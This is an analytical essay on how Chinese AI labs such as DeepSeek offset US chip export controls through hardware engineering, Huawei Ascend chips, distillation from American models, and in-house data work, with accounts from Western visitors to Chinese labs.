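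*DeepSeek-V4* also gives a rule for how fast the links need to be. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough to hide the communication behind 6.1 trillion operations per second of computation. Faster links bring little benefit beyond that threshold, and DeepSeek advises chipmakers not to devote more of the chip to them. If the rule holds, export controls on link speed are weak once software can hide the communication, but controls on arithmetic speed still constrain labs.

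Shorter number formats have begun to bring smaller gains. DeepSeek's V4 stores most of its expert parameters in 4 bits, which saves memory, but current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future hardware could do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

DeepSeek doesn't say which chips it used to pre-train V4, or for how long, so nobody can repeat the utilisation sum for it.

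### Training and serving on Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes how Huawei trained a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 of them. Utilisation was 30.0%, up from 18.9% in an earlier set-up with about 4,000 chips. Huawei reports that the model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1.

The team first simulated about 10,000 possible model designs to find one that suited the chips, because full-size trials would have cost too much. Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic power relative to the speed of their memory and links, which favours wide layers. The chosen design is almost identical to DeepSeek-V3, with the same number of layers and experts but layers about 7% wider. The engineers then separated traffic within servers from traffic between them, overlapped both with calculation, and moved experts between chips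 during training to even out the load. According to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), the same improvements raised utilisation by 35% for a smaller Huawei model.

Huawei's 30% utilisation is a share of a lower peak speed than DeepSeek's 39%. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports a training speed of 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per chip. DeepSeek's H800s processed about 1,540 per chip with a model of nearly the same size and shape. By that measure, Huawei's 6,000 chips matched the training speed of about 950 H800s. The comparison is rough, because the two runs may have used different number formats and lengths of text.

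The evidence that DeepSeek trains on Ascend chips is weaker. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had carried out full post-training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training usually takes far less computing than pre-training, so this does not show that the cluster could have pre-trained the model. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, notes that Chinese chipmakers have done well in inference but are struggling with training, which is far more complex.

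DeepSeek's next major model, V5, may be a real test of Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites industry sources who say the company plans to train the model on them. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the Ascend 950.

Inference on Huawei's chips is already in commercial use. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on them (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). The code was already handling large-scale traffic, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026). In September DeepSeek had released Ascend versions of its basic libraries, including those for matrix multiplication and communication between experts. Shan and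 Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the partnership as a trade in which DeepSeek gets computing power it needs but can't otherwise buy, and Huawei, which has no leading AI lab, gets one to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

### Skills from a hedge fund

Allen traces DeepSeek's engineering skill to its parent company, High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. High-frequency traders try to react to news a few billionths of a second before their rivals, so they work hard to make their data centres fast. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many of these chips.

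High-Flyer designed its own cluster instead of buying Nvidia's complete system. According to the company's figures, which NSDPI cites, the cluster delivers nearly 80% of the performance of Nvidia's system for 60% of the cost, or about a third more performance for the same money.

High-Flyer began this work before the first export controls, which weakens the argument that a shortage of chips made DeepSeek efficient. Allen adds that American labs were also pursuing efficiency and had strong financial reasons to. The controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, since its server limit and much of its communication code address the H800's slow links. American labs have engineers with similar skills, and people at leading ones told Allen that they also recruit from high-frequency trading.

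### How much the engineering can explain

The published gains in speed are all modest compared with a tenfold gap in computing.

| Technique | Gain in speed | Compared with | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic (DeepSeek-V3) | less than 2× | 16-bit arithmetic | Pre-training |
| Overlapping communication with calculation (DeepSeek-V3) | up to about 2× | doing one after the other | Pre-training |
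| Huawei's improvements (Pangu Ultra MoE) | 1.59× | Huawei's earlier set-up | Pre-training |
| Handling experts in waves (DeepSeek V4) | 1.50× to 1.73× | well-optimised separate steps | Inference |

The factors in the first two rows multiply to at most 4, which would reduce a tenfold gap to 2.5-fold. But the two techniques partly work against each other, because faster arithmetic leaves less time to hide communication. And a lab would gain the full factor only over a competitor that used neither technique.

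V3's measured speed gives a firmer estimate because it reflects everything DeepSeek did, including the 8-bit arithmetic. A competitor training in 16 bits on H100s at 30% utilisation would get about 297 trillion useful operations per second from each chip. DeepSeek got 385 trillion, or 1.3 times as many. If the competitor reached only the 18.9% utilisation that Huawei started from, DeepSeek's advantage would be 2.1 times. These advantages would shrink a tenfold gap to between 4.8 and 7.7 times. Hardware engineering could close the gap entirely only if the competitor's utilisation were below 4%.

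NSDPI mentions a claimed training speedup of about 45 times but doesn't explain what the comparison is. By the same reasoning, low-level engineering alone can't explain this figure, because DeepSeek's chips would have had to start at less than 1% of their peak. The figure must reflect savings from the model's design or a very weak starting point.

American labs probably use many of the same techniques, so even 1.3 may be too high. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia's software supported 8-bit training for some time before V3, although no large open model had used it. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips handle fine-grained scaling factors in hardware, so a lab that can buy them no longer needs DeepSeek's workaround. Allen reports that US firms had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques but not published them, and were adopting others. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their utilisation,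 so the comparison cannot be exact.

Much of the work on communication also only made up for bandwidth that Nvidia had cut from the H800. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network between H800 servers would limit V3 inference to 67 tokens per second per user, even under ideal conditions. On a newer Nvidia system that links 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, the theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens per second.

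Newer chips can also make up for poor utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady utilisation of 21% in pre-training on Nvidia's B300, well below DeepSeek-V3's 35% on the H800 by the same formula. But the B300 has a much higher peak speed, so each chip did about 470 trillion useful operations per second, nearly 40% more than each H800.

A better argument for hardware engineering is that it made V3's design practical. Spreading many small experts across servers works well only if the chips can keep computing while data moves between servers. Even so, the saving came mostly from the algorithm. Without any of this overlap, the run would have taken about twice as long, and V3's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B would have fallen from tenfold to roughly fivefold.

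The gains in inference may matter more than those in pre-training. More efficient inference leaves more chips for research and reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning on long tasks. Part of the gain comes from reusing earlier computation. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that 56.3% of incoming tokens on DeepSeek's H800 servers were already in a cache. V4's savings on texts of a million tokens are larger than any in the table, but they too come mainly from model design, and outsiders do not know how efficient attention is in closed American models.

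The leading American labs do not train on Ascend chips, so they gain nothing when the software for those chips improves. For DeepSeek, each Ascend chip that can run its models for customers may free an Nvidia chip for training. How much computing this adds depends on how many Ascend chips Huawei can make.

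## Training on the outputs of American models

A lab that can't get enough chips can pay for answers computed on someone else's chips. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, a former Alibaba engineer says this is attractive because an American model answers a difficult question once, at some expense, and a Chinese team keeps the answer to train its own model.

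Generating the answers takes little compute. A hypothetical teacher model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, at two operations per parameter, would need 2 × 10²² FLOP to write 100 billion tokens, or half a percent of DeepSeek-R1's training compute. The answers are valuable because of what the American lab had already spent on training the teacher, experiments and data from human experts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". He thinks it suits labs that have more money than they can spend on scarce chips, and that getting access to a banned model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

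The original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, transfers more information per token than copied text does. Suppose a passage begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 80%, "Sydney" 15% and "Melbourne" 5%. The student then learns by minimising

loss = −Σ q(i) × log p(i)

where q(i) is the teacher's probability for token i, p(i) is the student's, and the sum runs over every possible token. This teaches the student that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. A customer who sees only the word "Canberra" has to train on −log p(Canberra), which carries no information about the alternatives. Lambert prefers to call such copied text synthetic data.

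### The accusations

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China. In passages quoted in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), OpenAI says it observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, and that these employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs automatically. It adds that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting chains of reasoning and now combined generated data, large-scale cleaning and training on judgments of which answer is better. The passages give no figures for how much output was collected.

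Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). The last column of the table below applies Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

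| Lab | Date of Anthropic's claim | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | nearly 29 million | 290 to 725 billion |

Anthropic says that Moonshot's and MiniMax's operators mostly sought Claude's abilities in coding and using software tools, and that Moonshot's also sought its computer vision. DeepSeek's operators collected Claude's reasoning on a range of tasks, had it grade answers against scoring guides, and asked it for politically safe versions of sensitive answers.

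Anthropic's evidence comes from its own account records. It matched internet addresses, request metadata and other traces to each lab, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their services. Anthropic says it traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, the campaign's operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

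Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers December 2025 to August 2026. According to ThePrint, Anthropic said it had disrupted attacks from seven China-based labs during that period, including Xiaomi, and again called Alibaba's the largest.

In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The memo did not name any companies, Defense One (2026) noted. According to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios said that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model but defended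 distillation that makes models smaller and more efficient.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies said these companies had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Taken literally, that is roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, which would make the estimates in the table at least ten times too high.

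Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents from Chinese organisations. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan describes training a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating programming agents. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military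 researchers training on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

These papers are good evidence because nobody had to infer who was behind an account. But the projects are small, and the named teacher models were mostly well behind the frontier by the time the papers appeared. The papers show that training on American models' outputs is ordinary in Chinese research, but not that it produced Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.

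### Replies and interests

Beijing has called the accusations baseless (DW, *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground*, 2026), and the Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In private talks in Chengdu in July, however, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by Reuters.

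Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about its researchers' paper. It also had not answered the state-run *Global Times* about Anthropic's letter when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article's expert, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly. Tian does not dispute the account records in any detail.

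Anthropic does have money at stake. Osmonbekov's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) discusses the dispute in light of the company's planned IPO, in which the share price depends on how well it can defend its lead. Anthropic benefits if officials believe that Chinese labs can't keep up without its models, but investors may not like to hear that competitors can copy its product cheaply.

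Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses the American companies of a double standard. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early academic models, were also trained on GPT outputs, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The article also cites the American coding tool Cursor, whose Composer 2 model is based on Kimi K2.5, but that comparison is weaker because Moonshot had published K2.5's parameters for others to download. The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but it doesn't affect whether the records are accurate.

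If Anthropic attributed the accounts correctly, its logs show who took outputs, how many, and on which subjects. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model also suggests that it had a working system for using what it collected. The logs don't show what the labs did with the outputs. A lab may have discarded most of them, used them in a failed experiment, or trained a model on them that it never released. It may also have copied from other American models, which Anthropic's logs don't cover.

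Measuring the benefit would require training the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without it. The accused labs could do this, but none has published such a test.

### What a student can learn

The nearest public substitute is an experiment in which DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its own R1 model. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions.

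| Model | Parameters per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student does a fifth as much arithmetic per token as its teacher, R1. It scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH, but only about 69% as high on GPQA and 70% as high on AIME, so the MATH result alone overstates how far distillation closed the gap. Epoch AI likewise finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but cut the compute needed for a given GPQA score only severalfold.

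Epoch AI classifies this experiment as distillation in the strict sense, which would make it a poor guide to what a customer can do with finished text. But Epoch AI also describes the training data as 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, which is consistent with ordinary training on text. The total of 4 billion tokens is tiny compared with a pre-training corpus.

There is less evidence of how distillation affects a broader range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and therefore with a sixth of the training compute. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training method, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on distillation's contribution to that saving.

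OpenAI's "mini" models, which learn from its larger ones, give another rough indication. Their speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than the larger models, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do noticeably worse on tasks that depend on remembering facts. OpenAI could also train them on more than the larger models' finished answers, because it owns both.

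Based on these cases, Anson Ho tentatively guesses in the Epoch AI essay that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. The cases measure savings in different units (tokens for Olmo 3, parameters for the mini models), and none involves a Chinese lab learning from Claude. A severalfold saving would still be larger than any that DeepSeek achieved through low-level engineering. Distillation also meets Ho's test for whether a technique can help close a gap, because the leading lab has no stronger outside model to copy.

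### Whether the volumes were large enough

Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have had more than a negligible effect on V4, and suspects they came from a small team that many others at DeepSeek didn't know about. DeepSeek used more than five times as many examples to teach the Qwen models, and the exchanges served several unrelated purposes. So although DeepSeek is the best known of the accused companies, the accusation against it does the least to explain a company's progress.

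Lambert estimates that the figures for Moonshot and MiniMax are larger, totaling 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly MiniMax's. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, because Olmo 3, which he helped build, used 20 billion tokens of example answers in the equivalent stage. Alibaba's reported total is even larger.

The number of exchanges can overstate the amount of useful training data. Anthropic did not specify whether the traffic came through its programming interface, its chat app or its coding tool. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task, so 13 million exchanges could contain far fewer complete examples. Much of what developers call distillation uses a model to clean and reorganise existing text, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones.

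More data from a stronger teacher doesn't reliably help either. Lambert says researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's outputs. His later post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* adds that the builders of leading open datasets have struggled to adapt their recipes to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. If that holds for Chinese labs, they may be able to get some of what they gain from Claude from open models instead, including one another's.

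### Traces of a teacher

Some analysts look for evidence in the finished models. In a method called "slop forensics", they count the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then arrange the models by similarity into something like a family tree. Ho says one could conclude from the results that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. He is unsure how much weight to give this, partly because he has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek.

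Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's reasoning text, since a model learning to predict the next token picks up groups of words that recur in its training data. In February, a test version of DeepSeek's chatbot reminded ChinaTalk's writers of GPT-4 in its phrasing and eagerness to please.

Such resemblances are weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the web now contains a lot of text written by American models and an ordinary crawl will collect some of it. They are also a poor way to judge how much a lab benefited. A model can pick up a turn of phrase from a few thousand examples without getting better at mathematics, and a lab that rewrites copied answers in another style might gain a lot without its model sounding like the original.

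### Seeding a skill

The disagreement about how much distillation matters is mostly about the training that follows it. Beren Millidge, who earlier argued that most algorithmic progress is data progress, credits the Chinese labs' own work, arguing that they use distilled examples mainly to get a skill started and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Another model's answers can't replace the model's own attempts in reinforcement learning, because the training has to correct the tendencies of the model being trained.

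The value of a good start follows from the way reinforcement learning works. Under DeepSeek's method, GRPO, a group of attempts that all fail teaches the model nothing. If the model solves a share p of its attempts, the chance that a group of eight includes at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)⁸

If p is 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred is useful. If copied examples raise p to 5%, about a third are, so the lab gets about 42 times as many useful groups from the same amount of computing. But if the model already succeeds 20% of the time, doubling the rate to 40% raises the useful share only from 83% to 98%. By this arithmetic, distillation helps a great deal with a skill the student hardly has, but little with one it has partly mastered. Lambert's example of the first case is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

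Millidge says that labs can manage without the copied examples by letting a model make many attempts, keeping the rare successes and training on those. DeepSeek has also shown that reinforcement learning alone can turn a base model into a reasoning model, though the result was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly. Millidge treats the extra computing as a minor drawback, but it may be a serious one for a lab short of chips, and the labs accused of copying have the least computing to spare.

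Lambert's view has shifted in the same direction as Millidge's. He thinks distillation mattered more before labs scaled up reinforcement learning, when example answers accounted for more of a model's final performance. Now those answers are only the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and training by trial and error. He also doubts the White House's account of Kimi K3, because he believes Fable 5 came too late to have helped train it. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, but that doesn't show that the outputs were used to train K3. Both writers have a stake in the question, since Lambert builds open models partly from other models' outputs and Millidge's company, Zyphra, also distils.

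The analyst Ben Thompson, to whom Lambert was replying, argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Anthropic's report that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers partly supports this. Lambert objects that there were very few samples, that such graders are messy, and that nobody could afford to use a model like Fable at the required scale.

Using American models to write tasks for reinforcement learning may matter more. Anthropic says distillers try to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks this way. Millidge lists the variety and robustness of training environments among the real bottlenecks, and DeepSeek credits better tasks and data with nearly all of V4.1-Flash's post-training gains. If American models help write those tasks, they contribute to the stage that Millidge and Lambert regard as the labs' own achievement. However, DeepSeek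 says it uses its own models to write tasks, and no public experiment measures how much a stronger outside model would add.

The US agencies call distillation "the core" of the accused companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Anthropic says more cautiously that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part". Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The published support for all these claims is the volume and organisation of the copying. This is strong evidence that the companies wanted the data, since they presumably wouldn't run millions of queries for data they thought useless. But it doesn't show how much the data helped, so it can't establish that distillation was the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation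 was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A model trained on another model's outputs can surpass it, so a lab that copies this way doesn't have to stay behind permanently. Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which was ahead of the larger Opus model for a time, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus.

### If the outputs stopped

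Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, expects that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback. Xu sees distillation as a remedy for a shortage of good data, which affects independent labs such as DeepSeek and MiniMax most. Labs inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business, so Xu thought they needed distillation less, and at the time Anthropic had not accused any of them. Anthropic later claimed that Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign, which counts against Xu's view that labs inside large companies need it less.

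Millidge thinks Chinese labs could pay local experts to write out solutions, as American labs do, but that they prefer to query American models because it is much cheaper. The Fudan article dismisses the accusations but concedes that American restrictions might raise the cost of late-stage training and cause a temporary shortage of good synthetic data.

Chip controls do little to stop the copying itself. Anthropic argues that extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips, but training on the answers takes little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter model for one pass over the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used would take about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, 32 H800s could do it in under a day. Training a model of V3's design on even 400 billion tokens would take less than 3% of its pre-training compute.

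Anthropic's argument applies better to the later stages of training, since a lab still needs many chips for the reinforcement learning that makes a skill first learned through distillation dependable. The controls in force when Osmonbekov wrote did not cover unauthorised distillation. A bill to deter it, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, passed a House committee in April 2026. Lambert expects limits on distillation to be far harder to enforce than limits on chip shipments, and thinks restricting chips would have much more effect.

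## What Chinese researchers and visitors say

Lab staff know things that benchmarks don't reveal, such as how many chips they have and which experiments they had to give up. In late April 2026, a group of writers and researchers from the United States and Britain went to ask them, spending nine days in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Kevin Xu, a member of the group, estimates in Interconnected that they spoke to people from about 85% of China's leading AI labs.

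Most of the travellers reported that Chinese labs are short of chips. Because they mostly attended the same meetings and heard the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than independent reports would be. They also drew different conclusions. Kai Williams travelled for Understanding AI, whose headline was that compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI. Another traveller's newsletter said that American sanctions had created their own toughest competition. Both could be right, since a shortage can slow a lab and also push it to become more efficient.

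### Hosts and guests

The labs had their own reasons for hosting the group. Nathan Lambert told the interviewer Grace Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that two to four communications or operations staff usually sat in, and three to five at Alibaba. Alex Colville, who was also on the trip, warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the people they met were trying to make a good impression. Colville also quotes an anonymous source in *The Beijing News* who called the visit a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas and hoped that companies like Apple and Walmart would adopt them.

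The visitors were also polite and didn't ask about smuggled chips, which Xu thinks some labs may be using. Lambert wanted to build relationships that would allow more sensitive questions later. In a comment on Lambert's account, *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects), a reader who claimed to work at one of them said that the rivalry between the labs was real and that Lambert had probably missed it because "people did not want to show it to a visitor".

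The visitors' impressions differed even on things they could see, such as working hours. In *Eight Days in China*, White (2026) reports seeing about six engineers in an office on a holiday weekend and calls the idea that Chinese researchers simply work longer hours a myth. Xu describes staff who worked through a national holiday and probably slept on cots in the hallway.

### The shortage of Nvidia chips

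Lambert heard that Nvidia's chips are the standard for training and that "everyone is limited in progress by not having more". Xu calls a lack of computing power the most immediate obstacle to scaling up. But Xu points out that American researchers, who have far more chips, also complain about having too few, so such complaints prove little by themselves.

The details are more convincing. One lab told the group how long its pre-training run had taken, and Lambert was shocked. He says most American companies now avoid runs of more than a few months because a failure would waste too much time. A lab with only small clusters has to train for longer, like the hypothetical competitor that needed 333 days to make up for its missing chips. The lab had little to gain by revealing how long its run took, since Lambert thought a failed run might have endangered the whole company.

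One founder told Afra Wang that buying Huawei chips is required but that their company doesn't use them (Wang 2026, in *Mandate of AI*). Lambert heard the same from labs with few customers, but labs with many customers said Huawei's chips work well for inference.

Accounts conflict on whether Chinese labs also train on Huawei chips. Lambert told Shao that only tiny models had been trained on them and dismissed the claim that DeepSeek's models were. White writes that Zhipu AI trained its 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, but also that about 80% of the company's computing is Nvidia and that it uses its Huawei chips mainly for inference. Both of White's statements could be true if GLM-5 was an exception. Lambert's claim that only tiny models were trained on Huawei chips is too strong in any case, because Huawei has described training a 718-billion-parameter model of its own.

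### Computing abroad

According to White, several labs do a meaningful part of their training in Singapore and other places where advanced chips are available, and see this as practical planning rather than evasion. Xu says most labs still use Nvidia chips they bought before the controls tightened, and some rent capacity from large cloud companies, which was legal at the time.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), who visited the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, describe the shortage of computing as "a managed condition rather than a crisis" in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. People in the industry repeatedly told Alvin Wang Graylin that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading ones. Graylin concludes that training the most advanced models still depends largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which labs access through partners abroad. Paul Triolo reports an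 allegation that Moonshot AI has used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia.

If this is right, some of what outsiders credit to Chinese efficiency comes from chips they haven't counted. Neither Graylin nor Triolo says how many chips are involved, so their accounts can't show how much. Graylin still thinks the controls hurt the labs, partly because their engineers have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips.

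Many of the people Graylin met also had requests for Washington, most often that it remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several argued that restricting chips makes AI less safe, because labs short of computing power test less thoroughly. Colville's visit to Moonshot gives some reason to doubt this. Researchers there cited their limited computing power as a reason not to study the dangers of superintelligence, but they also called AI safety research "overrated", so they might not spend extra chips on it.

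### Data bought and data made

Lambert had heard that OpenAI and Anthropic pay more than $10 million for some individual reinforcement learning environments, and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. The group asked whether Chinese labs bought the same products or had their own suppliers. It was told that China has data vendors, but their work is relatively poor and labs often do better to make their own. Researchers spend much of their time building environments. ByteDance and Alibaba can also use in-house teams to label data.

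White goes further and says China has no data economy. According to White, the labs pre-train mostly on public web crawls, along with proprietary collections and, to varying degrees, the outputs of American models. Most of the text is English, even at Chinese labs, because the benchmarks that bring international recognition are overwhelmingly in English.

Some Chinese labs do buy data, but later than American labs. A researcher in Beijing told Shao in February that American labs pay tens of millions of dollars for unusual datasets and insist on exclusive use for a time. Chinese labs, the researcher said, wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end, then pay a tenth or a twentieth of the price. This account is second-hand and comes from one unnamed person, but it would explain how a lab could get good data cheaply and still be a few months behind. Lambert found it plausible because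 vendors also make data for popular tests once and sell it to several customers.

Buying data late works only if someone else has already paid for it. Experts in law, health care and finance charge hundreds of dollars an hour to write and check training material. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs will pay for this work and expects American models to pull ahead in those fields. Graylin sees a Chinese advantage in medicine, where one company described free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year. Those records may well produce better medical models, but they don't explain how Chinese labs keep up in coding or mathematics.

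A weak data market is consistent with the data and algorithm route, but it suggests that any Chinese advantage in data comes from the labs' own work. This fits DeepSeek's description of how it generates and repairs its training tasks. However, the people who told Lambert that vendors' data was poor were often building the in-house alternative, so they may overrate it.

### Claude in the office

The visitors learned little about distillation. Lambert told Shao that the biggest unknown was how much Chinese companies try to break through the protections on American models and how much they simply pay for answers like other customers. Staff had good reason to avoid the subject because Anthropic had publicly accused several of their employers two months earlier, so their silence is not evidence either way.

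They talked freely about using American models to write software. Nearly all the developers Lambert met used Claude for this, although Anthropic doesn't offer it in China, and Colville met technicians who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build their own models. If Claude makes these engineers faster, it contributes to Chinese progress even if none of its answers are used as training data. Outsiders would see the result as better Chinese algorithms, data work or low-level code. None of the travellers tried to estimate the size of this contribution.

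### What lab leaders say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. But in May 2026 DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, raising 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang himself (The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026)).

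Liang told investors in the round that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources". Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes this from minutes seen by the business news service Yicai, and explains that Liang meant computing power rather than talent or technology. A document that appeared to be a full transcript leaked on 23 July, and Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) interprets it the same way.

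The transcript is probably genuine, at least in substance. Two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported that Liang would put open research ahead of making money, which is one of the transcript's themes. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) more cautiously call the remarks "widely attributed" to Liang. They report that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread.

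Liang was speaking in private and had no need to impress Washington. But the audience was deciding whether to invest, and Liang's message suited them: DeepSeek already had the people and methods, and money might buy what it lacked.

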